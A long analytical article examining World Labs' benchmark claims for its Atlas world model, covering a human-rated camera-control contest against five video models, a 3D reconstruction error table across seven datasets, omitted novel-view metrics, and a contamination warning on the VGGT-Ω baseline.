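Users could supply some of the missing measurements, but World Labs' terms may discourage them. The company forbids customers from using its services for "competitive analysis or benchmarking". The ban is aimed at rivals such as Viggle if "competitive" also describes "benchmarking", but if it describes only "analysis", an independent researcher who measured Atlas's errors on a standard dataset could be breaking the contract.

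The rules for unreleased products are stricter. Users must keep their feedback and any information they receive about the product confidential. A partner who found in September that Atlas made doorways too narrow would have needed permission to say so publicly, unless World Labs had agreed to different terms for the preview. The early users who praised Atlas on X presumably had that permission, which is another reason not to treat their posts as a representative sample.

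## Judging the camera-control test

World Labs backs its claim of precise camera control with a contest in which people compared videos. Each trial went roughly like this, according to World Labs:

1. The company paired one image with a camera path made up of one to three film movements, such as a pan (turning on the spot), a truck (moving sideways) or a crane (moving up or down).
2. Atlas received the image and the path itself, as camera poses. A rival video model received the image and a description of the path in words.
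3. Each model produced a video.
4. Raters from outside the company picked the model that better followed the intended path.

Atlas won all five match-ups, taking 75% of the votes against MiniMax H3, 81% against Gemini Omni Flash, 86% against Happy Horse 1.1, 93% against FLUX 3 and 94% against Seedance 2.5. World Labs says the lead grows as paths become more complex, but it published no breakdown of the votes by number of movements.

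These shares measure how often raters preferred Atlas, not how accurately it followed the camera path. If Atlas always missed the path by one degree and a rival always missed it by five, attentive raters would choose Atlas nearly every time. They would do the same if the errors were 20 and 40 degrees.

### What the words leave out

The biggest problem with the test is that Atlas and its rivals got different information. Suppose a camera starts four metres from a statue, level with its face. The intended path takes the camera 30 degrees around the statue to the right while it rises two metres, always aimed at the face. By the end, the camera has moved

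$$4\sin 30^\circ = 2.0 \text{ m right}, \qquad 4(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 0.54 \text{ m forward}, \qquad 2.0 \text{ m up}.$$

It has also turned 30 degrees left and tilted down about 27 degrees to keep the face in the centre. Atlas receives all of this as numbers, along with the poses in between.

In film terms, the same path might be described as "arc right around the statue while craning up". A 45-degree arc with a one-metre rise fits that description equally well, but it ends about 1.4 metres from the intended position. The description also fits a camera that rises first and then circles, or one that stays level as the statue slides out of the bottom of the frame. Raters who knew the exact path could mark down all three results, even though each model had followed the prompt.

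World Labs hasn't published the prompts, so they may have included angles and distances. Numbers would help only partly, because a single photo doesn't fix the scale of a scene. A two-metre rise is modest beside a monument but enormous beside a figurine. Atlas has a similar problem, since its path also needs a unit of length.

World Labs doesn't specify how raters learned what the intended path was. If they read the same description the rival models were given, many different videos would have counted as correct, and the test was fairer than it looks. If they watched a preview of the exact path, Atlas had a large advantage.

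### How much better prompts might have helped

World Labs defends the comparison by saying that the rivals don't accept camera paths as a native input and that text is the most common way to describe camera movement. It admits that more careful wording or "creative multimodal prompts" might have helped some rivals.

Longer prompts alone may not improve camera control much. In *CT-1* (2026), two human experts judged whether videos matched a written description of a camera movement. The video model LTX-Video succeeded 45.5% of the time with extended prompts and 45.8% without them. For CogVideoX, the figures were 34.9% and 35.0%. Both models are older than the ones World Labs tested, and newer models may make better use of detail.

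Adding a reference video seems to help much more. In *PROWBench*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 a rough video in which coloured boxes stood in for people and objects while the camera moved along the required path. Neither model received the path as numbers. Over 40 five-second clips, the average rotation error was 3.4 degrees for MiniMax H3 and 3.6 for Seedance 2.5. Three models that did receive the numbers, EchoWM, SANA-WM and LingBot 2.0, had errors between 1.8 and 2.8 degrees, and a fourth, AlayaWorld v1.1, had an error of 9.4. MiniMax H3 had a lower position error than all four.

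Seedance 2.5 lost by the widest margin, but it can follow a camera path quite closely when given a suitable input. That makes it harder to treat the 94% as a judgment of the model itself.

The result has limits. Someone has to build the rough 3D scene first, which takes far more work than typing a sentence, and the boxes reveal the layout as well as the camera movement. MiniMax H3 also generated the first frames for the whole test, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may favour it. But the type of input clearly matters. With LynnReal-Omni, a model built on MiniMax H3, a reference video containing little more than boxes gave a rotation error of 6.9 degrees. Adding the ground, the sky and half of the background objects cut the error to 3.3 degrees.

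The best comparison for text prompts comes from *Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models, each through its normal interface. Its control score, from 0 to 100, combines camera error with accuracy in following movement commands. Models that take camera paths or movement commands averaged 57.3, while models directed by text averaged 32.5. The averages were 62.4 and 44.1, respectively, on short clips in which the camera moved forward and back, and 53.2 and 13.0 when it had to circle an object.

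World Labs' claim about complex paths is therefore plausible. But the same pattern would appear if words described harder paths less well, and another of Lu and colleagues' results supports this explanation. The text-directed models scored about 10 points higher than the others on whether their views fitted together as one 3D scene. They could produce a coherent place but had trouble following the requested path through it.

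Their results also reverse part of World Labs' ranking. Seedance 2.5 had the best control score of the eight text-directed models, at 43.2, while MiniMax H3 scored 32.5. In World Labs' comparisons against Atlas, MiniMax H3 did best of the five rivals and Seedance 2.5 did worst. Both rankings could be right, since the two tests used different images and paths, but differences in the prompts are an obvious possible explanation.

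Native camera input doesn't guarantee good control, so Atlas deserves some credit for its wins. Seedance 2.5, prompted with text, outscored three of the 19 models that Lu and colleagues steered with paths or commands. If Atlas hadn't followed the paths it was given, raters would presumably have noticed.

World Labs has shown that Atlas has a practical advantage. A film-maker who has an exact camera path in mind will probably get closer to it with Atlas than by describing it to any of the five rivals. For planning a shot, it doesn't much matter whether that advantage comes from the interface or the network behind it.

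The advantage may be smaller for someone who starts with only a sentence, because something has to turn the sentence into a camera path first. When *CT-1* used another AI model for that step, the older path-controlled models MotionCtrl and CameraCtrl succeeded 25.5% and 30.1% of the time, less often than the two text-directed models.

The test doesn't show that Atlas's underlying model is better at working out how a scene looks from a given position, because the rivals were never given the exact position. Some of their weakness may also be fairly easy to fix, since *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) describes a method that improved camera accuracy without retraining the video model.

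### What World Labs didn't report

The launch post leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the percentages:

- the number of trials, raters and votes
- whether raters could call a tie, and how the company counted ties
- the prompts it gave the rivals, and whether each model had one attempt or several
- how it chose the images
- the length of the videos
- whether raters knew which model had made which video.

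SiliconANGLE called the test a "blind human evaluation", but World Labs didn't. The company described its raters as "third-party", and outside raters could still have known which model made each video. Atlas's launch videos showed little movement within scenes, so even if the model names were hidden, raters who had seen a few Atlas videos could have learned to recognize them. Camera movement is also easier to judge in a still scene than in a street full of traffic.

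The choice of images could matter just as much. World Labs knew from developing Atlas which scenes it handled well, and images of tidy rooms might produce a different result from images of crowds or reflections. Drawing images at random from a public collection would have removed most of this worry.

The way ties are counted can change a headline figure a lot. If 100 votes split into 45 for Atlas, 15 for the rival and 40 ties, Atlas scores 75% when ties are dropped and 65% when each tie counts as half a win. Lu and colleagues counted ties as half-wins when they checked their automatic scores against people's judgments, and they reported using 20 raters and 90 cases covering six models.

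The number of votes determines how much of a result could be luck. For a share $p$ from $n$ independent votes, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a 75% share, the margin of error is 12 points with 50 votes, 8.5 with 100 and about 4 with 400. With 50 votes, Atlas's share against MiniMax H3 could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%.

Votes are rarely independent, however. If ten people watch the same two videos and one of the videos goes obviously wrong, they'll probably all vote the same way. Suppose 400 votes came from 40 pairs of videos with ten raters each, and votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of votes would be

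$$\frac{400}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.3} \approx 108,$$

and the margin would double to about 8 points. Adding raters helps much less than adding images and paths.

Atlas's lead is still unlikely to be a fluke. Even with only 20 independent votes, a split as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time if raters had no preference, and the other four shares are more lopsided. The order of the rivals is much less certain. With 100 independent votes per match-up, the six-point gap between MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be noise. The one-point gap between FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.5 means very little.

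A larger sample would also not correct the unequal inputs. It would only show more precisely whether a model given the exact camera path beats a model given a description of it.

### A fairer test

Comparing Atlas with models that accept camera paths would improve the test. *World in World* (2026) kept the inputs equal by giving every method the same source video and target path, with the path converted to each method's camera format. World Labs could do the same with a single image instead of a video. It could then run MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 separately, with reference videos as well as text, and publish the prompts.

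The next step is to measure the camera's movement instead of asking people about it. Software such as Depth Anything 3 can estimate from a finished video where the camera was in each frame. If $R_i$ is the rotation that the path requires at frame $i$ and $\hat R_i$ is the rotation recovered from the video, the rotation error is the angle between them:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat R_i^{\top} R_i) - 1}{2}\right).$$

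Position takes more work, because a video alone doesn't reveal whether the camera moved two metres through a real garden or two centimetres through a model of one. Researchers therefore often shift, rotate and rescale the whole recovered path to match the target as well as possible. *GameWeaver* (2026) writes this fit as

$$\min_{s,\,Q,\,b} \sum_i \left\lVert sQ\hat c_i + b - c_i \right\rVert^2,$$

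where $c_i$ and $\hat c_i$ are the required and recovered camera positions, $s$ is the scale, $Q$ a rotation and $b$ a shift. The distances that remain after the fit are the translation error.

There are several ways to summarise those distances. *WorldCast* (2026) reports the overall distance from the target path and also the errors in the steps between consecutive frames. Reporting both helps to separate a camera that drifts slowly off course from one that shakes. *Autoregressive View Model* (2026) divides the average position error by twice the cameras' average distance from the starting point, then combines this relative error $\bar t$ with the average rotation error $\bar r$ in degrees:

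$$100\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\bar r}{15}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar t}{0.5}\right)}.$$

The test caps rotation error at 15 degrees and relative translation error at 0.5, and reaching either cap brings the score to zero. Errors of 3 degrees and 0.1 would give a score of 80.

The fit can hide mistakes that any human rater would catch. If the path requires a straight move to the left and the camera goes right, rotating the recovered path by 180 degrees makes it match the required path perfectly. The rotation error is also zero, provided the camera never turned. The fit also rescales the path, so a camera that covers only half the required distance isn't penalized. Aligning only the first frame, and setting the scale from the depth of objects in the input image, would expose both errors. Pans need separate treatment because the camera stays in place, so there's no path to fit.

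For these reasons, a good test would keep the human raters and add the measurements. It would also include long videos. Lu and colleagues found that in minute-long videos, the control scores of five leading world models fell by an average of 27 points between the first five seconds and the last five. Atlas can generate a minute of video, so a test limited to short clips would miss any such decline.

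### How other models measure up

Many developers and researchers already report this kind of error. *WorldCrafter* (2026) compares ten models, including two versions of its own, over 725 generated videos. The table lists the paper's rotation errors, which appear to be in degrees, alongside results from the other two tests.

| Model | Control score, Lu and colleagues (higher is better) | Rotation error, *WorldCrafter* (lower is better) | Rotation error, Huang and colleagues (lower is better) |
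|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 | 81.6 | 16.1 | Not tested |
| Echo-WM | 70.7 | 21.5 | 1.8° |
| EVOKE | 66.5 | 26.0 | Not tested |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 64.2 | 19.9 | Not tested |
| SANA-WM | 59.4 | 23.5 | 2.7° |
| LingBot-World 2 | 58.5 | 30.6 | 2.8° |
| DreamX-World | 49.0 | 54.1 | Not tested |
| HY-WorldPlay | 45.3 | 34.1 | Not tested |

The three models that appear in all three tests had errors roughly ten times as large in *WorldCrafter* as in Huang and colleagues' clips. Differences in the camera paths and scenes presumably account for most of this gap. If World Labs reported a two-degree error for Atlas, readers would still need to know which camera paths were used in the test.

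Model rankings are more consistent across tests than error values are. The rankings of the table's eight models in *WorldCrafter* and in Lu and colleagues' test have a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. Running Atlas on an existing public test would therefore show a fair amount about how it ranks against other models, even if its error didn't carry over to other scenes.

Some researchers give position errors in metres, which are easier to picture. *AgiWorld* (2026) reports an average error of 1.05 metres for its own model on a set of exploration videos, against 1.32 metres for the best rival. Either error would be large for a robot going through a doorway.

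### What "pixel-perfect" would require

World Labs again used "pixel-perfect" without giving an error figure in its November post on the Frameboy demo. The phrase may just be marketing for "very precise", but taken literally it sets an extremely high standard.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera that points one degree away from its target shifts the centre of the picture by

$$1{,}000 \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 17 \text{ pixels}.$$

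Staying within one pixel would require the camera's direction to be correct to about 0.06 degrees. Every rotation error in the table is much larger than that.

Current methods of estimating a camera's path from video couldn't confirm such precision. Huang and colleagues tested their pose estimator on videos from a graphics engine, where they knew the true path, and it was off by 1.1 to 2.7 degrees on the scenes used for the 40 clips. By the same calculation, that is an error of 19 to 47 pixels before any error from the video model is added.

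A literal test would have to skip the estimator. A tester could build a detailed scene in a graphics engine, give Atlas several images of it and request a view from a known pose. The engine can render the correct picture from that pose, so the tester could measure how many pixels each corner and edge in Atlas's image is from its correct position. This would work only for parts of the scene that the input images show, because there's no right answer for the parts Atlas invents.

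### Tests since the public release

No outside group appears to have published a measurement of Atlas's camera error between the public release on 12 November and early December. Lu and colleagues' October comparison doesn't include Atlas. 爱范儿 tried the camera tools in November and described the results, but didn't measure whether the cameras ended up where its testers had placed them.

Testers can now run many camera paths through World Labs' API, so access is no longer the obstacle. A modest study could use still images instead of video. Five stills along each of 100 paths would cost about $20 if Marble's credit rate applies. The unclear wording of the company's ban on benchmarking may be a bigger deterrent.

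## Judging the 3D reconstruction scores

World Labs' second benchmark measures how accurately Atlas recovers the shape of a scene. In each trial, according to World Labs, a model receives a set of images with their camera poses and predicts a pointmap, which gives a 3D point for every input pixel. The tester compares the pointmap with the scene's true shape, usually measured with a laser scanner or a depth camera. Unlike the camera-control test, this benchmark needs no human raters, because every point has a correct position.

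Atlas had an average error of 25.3, against 28.7 for the runner-up, a model called Pi3X.

### What the error means

The metric is AbsRel, or absolute relative error. World Labs doesn't give its formula, but the usual form for pointmaps is

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert \hat p_i - p_i\rVert}{\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

where $p_i$ is the true position of point $i$ relative to the camera, $\hat p_i$ the predicted position and $N$ the number of points. World Labs reports its scores in thousandths, so 25.3 stands for $25.3 \times 10^{-3}$, or about 2.5% of the distance. For a wall four metres from the camera, the average errors of Atlas and Pi3X come to

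$$4 \times 0.0253 \approx 0.10 \text{ m}, \qquad 4 \times 0.0287 \approx 0.115 \text{ m}.$$

At the far side of a living room, then, Atlas's lead is worth a little under a centimetre and a half.

AbsRel divides the error by the distance because the same mistake matters more up close. A 10-centimetre error scores 200 on a cup half a metre away and 2 on a building 50 metres away.

A few bad points can dominate the average. Suppose a model places 990 of 1,000 points with an error of 1% and the other ten, perhaps along the edge of a window, with an error of 200%. Its score is 29.9, three times what it would be if every point had an error of 1%. Tan (2026) benchmarks methods that estimate shape from pairs of images and avoids this problem by ranking them on the share of points whose depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. When Tan ranked the same methods by AbsRel, the two rankings had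 correlations above 0.9. Outliers therefore matter more when interpreting a single score than when ranking models.

The score also doesn't directly measure how accurate dimensions are. If Atlas places both sides of a door frame 10 centimetres too far away, the door's width barely changes, but if it shifts them 10 centimetres sideways in opposite directions, a 90-centimetre door becomes 70 or 110 centimetres wide. The day after the launch, a commenter, ecthiender, asked on Hacker News whether Atlas could respect the exact sizes of walls and paintings. Nobody from the company replied, and the benchmark doesn't settle the question.

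### Seven datasets

The five baselines are open-source models that specialise in 3D reconstruction. Pi3X is a later version of Pi3, which, unlike some earlier models, doesn't treat one photo as the fixed reference for all the others. Depth Anything 3 is built on DINO, a general-purpose image model. MapAnything came from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (Keetha, Müller and colleagues, 2025), and VGGT-Ω came from the University of Oxford and Meta (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the remaining baseline by its rank.

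| Dataset | Atlas | Pi3X | Third-placed model | VGGT-Ω | Depth Anything 3 | MapAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU (objects on a table) | **8.6** | 11.1 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 18.2 |
| ETH3D (buildings, rooms and outdoor areas) | **9.3** | 18.7 | 25.4 | 11.4 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
| KITTI (streets filmed from a car) | **60.0** | 60.2 | 74.8 | 101.4 | 93.3 | 115.3 |
| NRGBD (computer-generated rooms) | **6.5** | 13.3 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 20.2 |
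| 7-Scenes (small indoor spaces) | **37.8** | 39.3 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Tanks and Temples (large objects and buildings) | 42.4 | 42.4 | 47.0 | **40.2** | 55.1 | 60.8 |
| ScanNet (indoor rooms) | **12.4** | 15.7 | 17.4 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | **25.3** | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 47.7 |

The averages are calculated correctly, and Atlas has the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, but its lead over Pi3X varies a lot. Atlas halves Pi3X's error on ETH3D and NRGBD, which account for about 68% of its total lead. On KITTI, 7-Scenes and Tanks and Temples, the two models are almost level. World Labs didn't report the number of scenes or the variation between them, so the gap of 0.2 on KITTI could easily be chance.

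A plain average also gives the most weight to datasets where every model does badly. KITTI, for example, contributes 40% of VGGT-Ω's total error. Recalculating the averages without certain datasets shows which parts of the ranking depend on them.

| Datasets included | Atlas | Pi3X | Third-placed model | VGGT-Ω | Depth Anything 3 | MapAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 25.3 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 47.7 |
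| Without KITTI | 19.5 | 23.4 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.3 | 36.4 |
| Without KITTI and ScanNet | 20.9 | 25.0 | 30.1 | 23.4 | 30.6 | 36.3 |
| Without ETH3D and NRGBD | 32.2 | 33.7 | 40.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 55.7 |

VGGT-Ω ranks fourth overall, third without KITTI, and second without KITTI and ScanNet. An architect who wants to reconstruct buildings might therefore consider it a closer rival to Atlas than Pi3X is, even though Pi3X has a better headline average.

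Atlas's first place is much more secure. No other model comes out ahead unless you discard at least five of the seven datasets. Atlas's error is 12% lower than Pi3X's by the ordinary average and 24% lower by the geometric mean, which compares models by the ratio of their errors on each dataset. If the individual scores are sound, Atlas won this test, but how World Labs produced them is harder to judge.

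### Rerunning every baseline

World Labs says it reproduced the results for all the baselines "to ensure a common and fair evaluation protocol". This was sensible, because scores copied from five papers might not have been comparable. Researchers often test on different images from the same dataset, or correct the predictions differently before scoring them.

But a common protocol can still favor the developer's own model. A developer may spend far more time getting its model to work well on a test than setting up each rival, so the rivals can underperform without anyone intending it. World Labs left out several details that outsiders would need to rule this out.

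The scores depend partly on how World Labs chose the images. Two photos taken a metre apart give more information about depth than two taken from nearly the same place. World Labs calls the inputs "sparse" but doesn't say how many images each model received. Some models work well with a handful of photos and poorly with long videos, and others the reverse, so the ranking might change with 50 images per scene.

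Image resolution can also affect the scores, because shrinking a photo can erase a chair leg or a railing, and models often do worse at image sizes they weren't trained on. World Labs could have run every model at one size, which might favor some over others, or run each at the size that suits it best.

World Labs also didn't say which checkpoints (saved versions) of the models it ran. Wang and colleagues trained versions of their model with between 0.2 billion and 10 billion parameters and found that the error in 3D points fell steadily as the models grew. Readers can't tell whether World Labs ran a large version or a small one. Atlas's size is also unknown, which makes its win harder to interpret. VGGT-Ω's checkpoints raise a separate concern about test data in the training set.

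Finally, World Labs didn't describe the settings it used for Atlas. Because generation starts from random noise, Atlas can produce a slightly different depth map each time. Averaging ten depth maps would usually reduce the error but take ten times the computation. VGGT-Ω produces its depth maps in a single pass. World Labs didn't report the number of attempts or the running time. Running time matters because a robot reacting to its surroundings may need a fast answer more than a slightly better one.

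### Which models could use the camera poses

The poses could have given Atlas a large advantage over models that work from images alone. If a model knows the exact pose and lens, it also knows the line in space on which each pixel's point must lie. It only has to work out how far along that line the point is. The error for a pixel with true depth $d$ and predicted depth $\hat d$ then simplifies to

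$$\frac{\lVert \hat p - p\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert} = \frac{|\hat d - d|}{d}.$$

A model without the poses has to estimate where each camera was and which way it pointed. Suppose it gets every depth right but thinks that one camera was turned a degree further to the left than it really was. A point four metres away then lands

$$4 \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 0.07 \text{ m}$$

from its true position, which would score about 17.5 in World Labs' units. That is more than the whole gap of 11.1 between Atlas and VGGT-Ω. A tester can remove an error that all the cameras share by rotating the entire reconstruction, but not a disagreement between cameras. If the tester instead scores each photo's points from that photo's own viewpoint, errors in the estimated poses have no direct effect. World Labs didn't specify which method it used.

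The baselines differ in what they accept:

- MapAnything can take poses, lens data or depth along with the images, as Keetha and colleagues describe.
- Depth Anything 3 works with or without known poses.
- Pi3X has an optional pose input.
- VGGT-Ω takes only images, and predicts the cameras and depth maps itself, according to Wang and colleagues.

World Labs' statement that the model receives images and poses in each trial therefore can't be literally true of the standard VGGT-Ω. The company may have scored VGGT-Ω using the cameras the model predicted, or combined its depth maps with the correct poses. The second method would be much more favorable to the model. World Labs may also have run the other baselines without their optional inputs.

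MapAnything's last place is slightly surprising, because the model can use poses. World Labs may have run it on images alone, but a simpler possible explanation is its size. MapAnything has 563 million parameters, less than half as many as Pi3 or the version of Depth Anything 3 listed beside it in Wizwand's *Point map estimation on TUM* (2026), a leaderboard that software compiles from research papers.

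A surveyor with a carefully tracked camera has poses and should prefer a model that can use them. Someone with three phone photos of a house usually has no poses, so software has to estimate them before Atlas can reconstruct anything, and any mistakes in those estimates carry over into the result. Ordinary users may therefore get worse results than the benchmark scores suggest, even if World Labs measured the scores perfectly.

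### Correcting the scale

Images alone don't fix a scene's scale, so a model that has nothing else to work from often gets the shape right and the size wrong. If it makes an otherwise perfect reconstruction 5% too large, its AbsRel is 50, almost twice Atlas's average. Testers often correct for this by multiplying all the predicted points by the number $s$ that makes the remaining error as small as possible:

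$$\min_s \sum_i \frac{\lVert s\,\hat p_i - p_i\rVert}{\lVert p_i\rVert}.$$

Known camera positions provide the same information, because they include the distances between the cameras. A model that receives them may need no correction.

*UniMetric* (Li, 2026) shows how much of the error can come from scale alone. Its method uses a vision-language model to estimate the heights of familiar objects in the images, measures the same objects in the reconstruction, and applies the single scale that best fits all of them, without otherwise changing the shape. Across nine reconstruction models, this reduced the average AbsRel for depth by 54.2%. If World Labs had not corrected the scale of any model's output, its image-only baselines would have been at a severe disadvantage.

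World Labs almost certainly corrected the scale, either by fitting it or by setting it from the known cameras. VGGT-Ω scored 9.7 on DTU, an error of about 1%, and an image-only model could hardly guess the absolute size of an object on a table that accurately.

The remaining question is whether it fitted one scale for each scene or one for each photo. Suppose a model sees two photos of a wall four metres away and puts the wall at 3.8 metres in one and 4.2 metres in the other, so the reconstruction contains two walls 40 centimetres apart. The score is 50 with one scale for the whole scene, but zero with a separate scale for each photo, because rescaling each photo removes both errors. Separate scales would hide the kind of inconsistency that a good reconstruction model needs to avoid, and would make the image-only models look better than they are.

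### How the reruns compare with other results

The baselines' published scores mostly use different images, metrics or corrections, so a reader can't compare them directly with World Labs' numbers, but can still check whether the ranking looks strange.

On TUM, a set of indoor videos that World Labs didn't use, the Wizwand leaderboard lists pointmap errors of 4.93 for Pi3, 8.86 for Depth Anything 3 and 11.32 for MapAnything. World Labs got the same order when it reran Pi3X, Depth Anything 3 and MapAnything. This is mildly reassuring, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and the leaderboard result is for Pi3 instead of Pi3X.

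Wang and colleagues report that VGGT-Ω substantially outperforms Depth Anything 3, but in World Labs' test its average error is only 7% lower, and it does worse on KITTI and ScanNet. Both findings could be right, since the paper's headline results include camera accuracy and scenes with moving objects, neither of which World Labs scored here.

In World Labs' own table, VGGT-Ω has the lowest error of the five baselines on DTU, ETH3D, NRGBD and Tanks and Temples, but it comes second to last on ScanNet, with three times Atlas's error. This is surprising because ScanNet consists of ordinary rooms, and the model did well on the artificial rooms in NRGBD. VGGT-Ω may have trouble with ScanNet's blurrier video frames, but a wrong setting or an unlucky choice of images would also produce this result. Outsiders can run the model themselves, so they could find the cause if World Labs released its list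 of ScanNet images and its scoring code. The answer matters more for the ranking of the rivals than for Atlas, which stays ahead even without ScanNet.

### What the comparison left out

In the introduction to its launch post, World Labs said Atlas outperformed "state-of-the-art models specialized for 3D reconstruction", but in the benchmark section it limited the claim to open-source models. Only the narrower claim matches the test, which included no commercial reconstruction service or unreleased research model.

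Also missing is conventional photogrammetry, an older technique that matches details across many overlapping photos and calculates their positions by geometry. It's slow and can fail on blank walls, where there's nothing to match, but surveyors rely on it for accurate measurements. Known camera poses would help it too, and researchers built DTU to test methods of this kind. In the Hacker News thread, edg5000 asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry "when accuracy is needed" and got no answer. Atlas might well win with only a few photos, but photogrammetry could be much harder to beat with 200 sharp, overlapping ones.

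More seriously, World Labs gave no score for novel view synthesis. It called Atlas "a major step forward" on this decades-old problem, and most of its reconstruction demonstrations depend on it. The benchmark evaluates points only at pixels in the input images, so it doesn't test anything the cameras didn't see. Atlas could get a perfect score on photos of the front of a house and still generate the back incorrectly.

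The benchmark tests Atlas's depth predictions for input pixels, but many of the launch results were generated frames with no explicit 3D model underneath, according to the cofounder in the Hacker News thread. Readers can infer very little about those frames from the published error. The pointmap benchmark would also miss two problems that commenters reported. One commenter, smusamashah, noticed dominoes appearing and disappearing in a launch video. Another, kkotak, found that a drum set and a vending machine in the worlds on the company's site looked like flat layers that a visitor couldn't walk around.

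### How researchers score new views

Researchers normally hold back some photos of a scene, have the model generate those views, and compare each generated image with the real photo, usually using more than one metric.

The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the images pixel by pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images,

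$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}).$$

The scores are in decibels, and higher is better. The best method in Wizwand's *Urban Scene Reconstruction on PandaSet Interpolation (test)* (2026) scores 24.93 on street scenes from PandaSet, a driving dataset. This means a typical error of 5.7% of the full brightness range.

PSNR can give a worse picture a higher score. If a model perfectly draws a close-up of a fence with black and white slats of equal width, but shifts it sideways by one slat, every pixel is wrong and the score is 0 decibels. A plain grey rectangle would score 6 decibels. Researchers therefore add metrics such as SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

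These metrics can rank methods differently. On the same PandaSet leaderboard, a method called GNet scores slightly higher than ordinary Gaussian splatting on PSNR (23.56 against 23.45) but lower on SSIM (68.9 against 70.7). A company that reported only one metric could choose whichever favoured its model.

Tests of Atlas need one further precaution because the model is designed to invent some of what it shows. A photo of the front of a sofa doesn't determine what the back looks like, and a model shouldn't lose points for guessing a plain back when the real one has a zip. A tester could use a laser scan to work out which parts of each withheld photo also appear in the input photos, then score only those parts for accuracy. People could separately judge whether the invented parts look plausible.

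The distance between the input cameras and the new view also matters. Generating a view halfway between two photos is much easier than generating a view of a roof from above using photos taken on the ground. World Labs chose the harder task for its generated flights above Stanford's Main Quad. It could have taken real drone photos from the same positions and published scores comparing the generated views with them.

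### Reconstruction tests since November

SiliconANGLE wrote at the launch that the real test would come when users could try to replicate World Labs' results. Users have been able to try since 12 November, but as of early December no outside group appears to have published measurements of Atlas's reconstruction accuracy.

The public evidence so far consists of impressions. 爱范儿 used the tools and said that much of a scene built from a single living-room photo is imagined, but it took no measurements. It also quoted Martin Casado, whose firm a16z is an investor in World Labs, as calling the release the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since the rise of generative AI.

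A rough independent test would cost about $52 if Marble's credit rate applies to Atlas. ETH3D, the dataset on which Atlas gained the most over Pi3X, has 13 high-resolution scenes with public laser scans, and a splat reconstruction of each costs 5,000 credits. A tester could calculate depth from each splat scene at the original camera positions and compare it with the scans. Converting the scenes to splats adds error, so the result wouldn't be directly comparable with World Labs' 9.3. A score near 10 would still support that figure, but a score of 50 could result from errors in either Atlas or the conversion.

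## Judging a comparison with a baseline under a contamination warning

Developers at Meta and Oxford released VGGT-Ω, one of the five baselines in the reconstruction test, in May 2026. On 18 August they posted a public warning that its results "may be inflated" because of contamination in an ancestor checkpoint, an earlier saved version that they had trained further to produce the released model. World Labs published its comparison 14 days later. Implicator reported that the launch post neither mentioned the warning nor named the checkpoint World Labs had run.

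VGGT-Ω estimates cameras and depths in a single pass, whereas older methods keep adjusting the cameras and points until they agree. Wang and colleagues report that it also works on scenes with moving people and cars, and that it can process more than 1,000 frames on one high-end chip. They trained it on about 3 million image sequences, plus 800,000 scenes from internet-style videos whose geometry they had worked out themselves.

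World Labs probably ran VGGT-Omega-1B-512, which the developers now label "no benchmarking". Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), the model's code repository, lists three versions, all with about a billion parameters. Only VGGT-Omega-1B-512 and a low-resolution version for matching scenes to text date from before the Atlas launch. The scores also fit this guess, since World Labs measured errors of 11.4 on ETH3D and 10.5 on NRGBD, close to the 12 and 10 that the developers first published, although the two teams used slightly different metrics.

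### How contamination passes from one checkpoint to the next

Suppose a benchmark includes photos of a particular office, and an early version of a model sees those photos during training, together with the correct depths. It may learn that the far wall of that office is six metres away without getting any better at judging other walls. The developers then continue training from that version, using only clean data. The weights of the model they eventually release are the ancestor's weights plus every later change:

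$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \theta_{\text{ancestor}} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_K$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and each $\Delta$ is the change from one training step. The clean data may gradually overwrite what the ancestor learned about the office, but nothing in the process is designed to remove it. The developers could check every image from the final stage of training and find nothing wrong.

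Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω in stages, starting from an existing image model, DINOv3. They first trained it for 160,000 steps on scenes with known geometry. They then copied the result into two networks, a teacher and a student, and trained the student for 50,000 steps to match the teacher's predictions on unlabelled video. The last 30,000 steps used known geometry again. Anything the model memorised in the first stage would have been in both the teacher and the student at the start of the second. The repository's front page doesn't specify which earlier model was contaminated or which benchmarks this affected.

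The paper also describes a case of memorisation that remained after training. In some scenes VGGT-Ω treated people as part of the ground, repeating a mistake in its training data. The mistake disappeared when the researchers averaged some of the model's weights with those of its predecessor, VGGT.

World Labs reran the baselines, but that doesn't remove contamination, because running a model doesn't change its weights. If the released model memorized the office wall during training, even a careful rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

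### Which way the bias runs

Contamination normally makes a model's measured error too low. VGGT-Ω had an average error of 36.4 in World Labs' test, against 25.3 for Atlas. If VGGT-Ω's true error is higher than 36.4, Atlas won by more than the published gap of 11.1.

The one dataset on which VGGT-Ω beat Atlas was Tanks and Temples, by 40.2 to 42.4. That loss may be spurious, because VGGT-Ω's true error would have to be only

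$$\frac{42.4}{40.2} - 1 \approx 5.5\%$$

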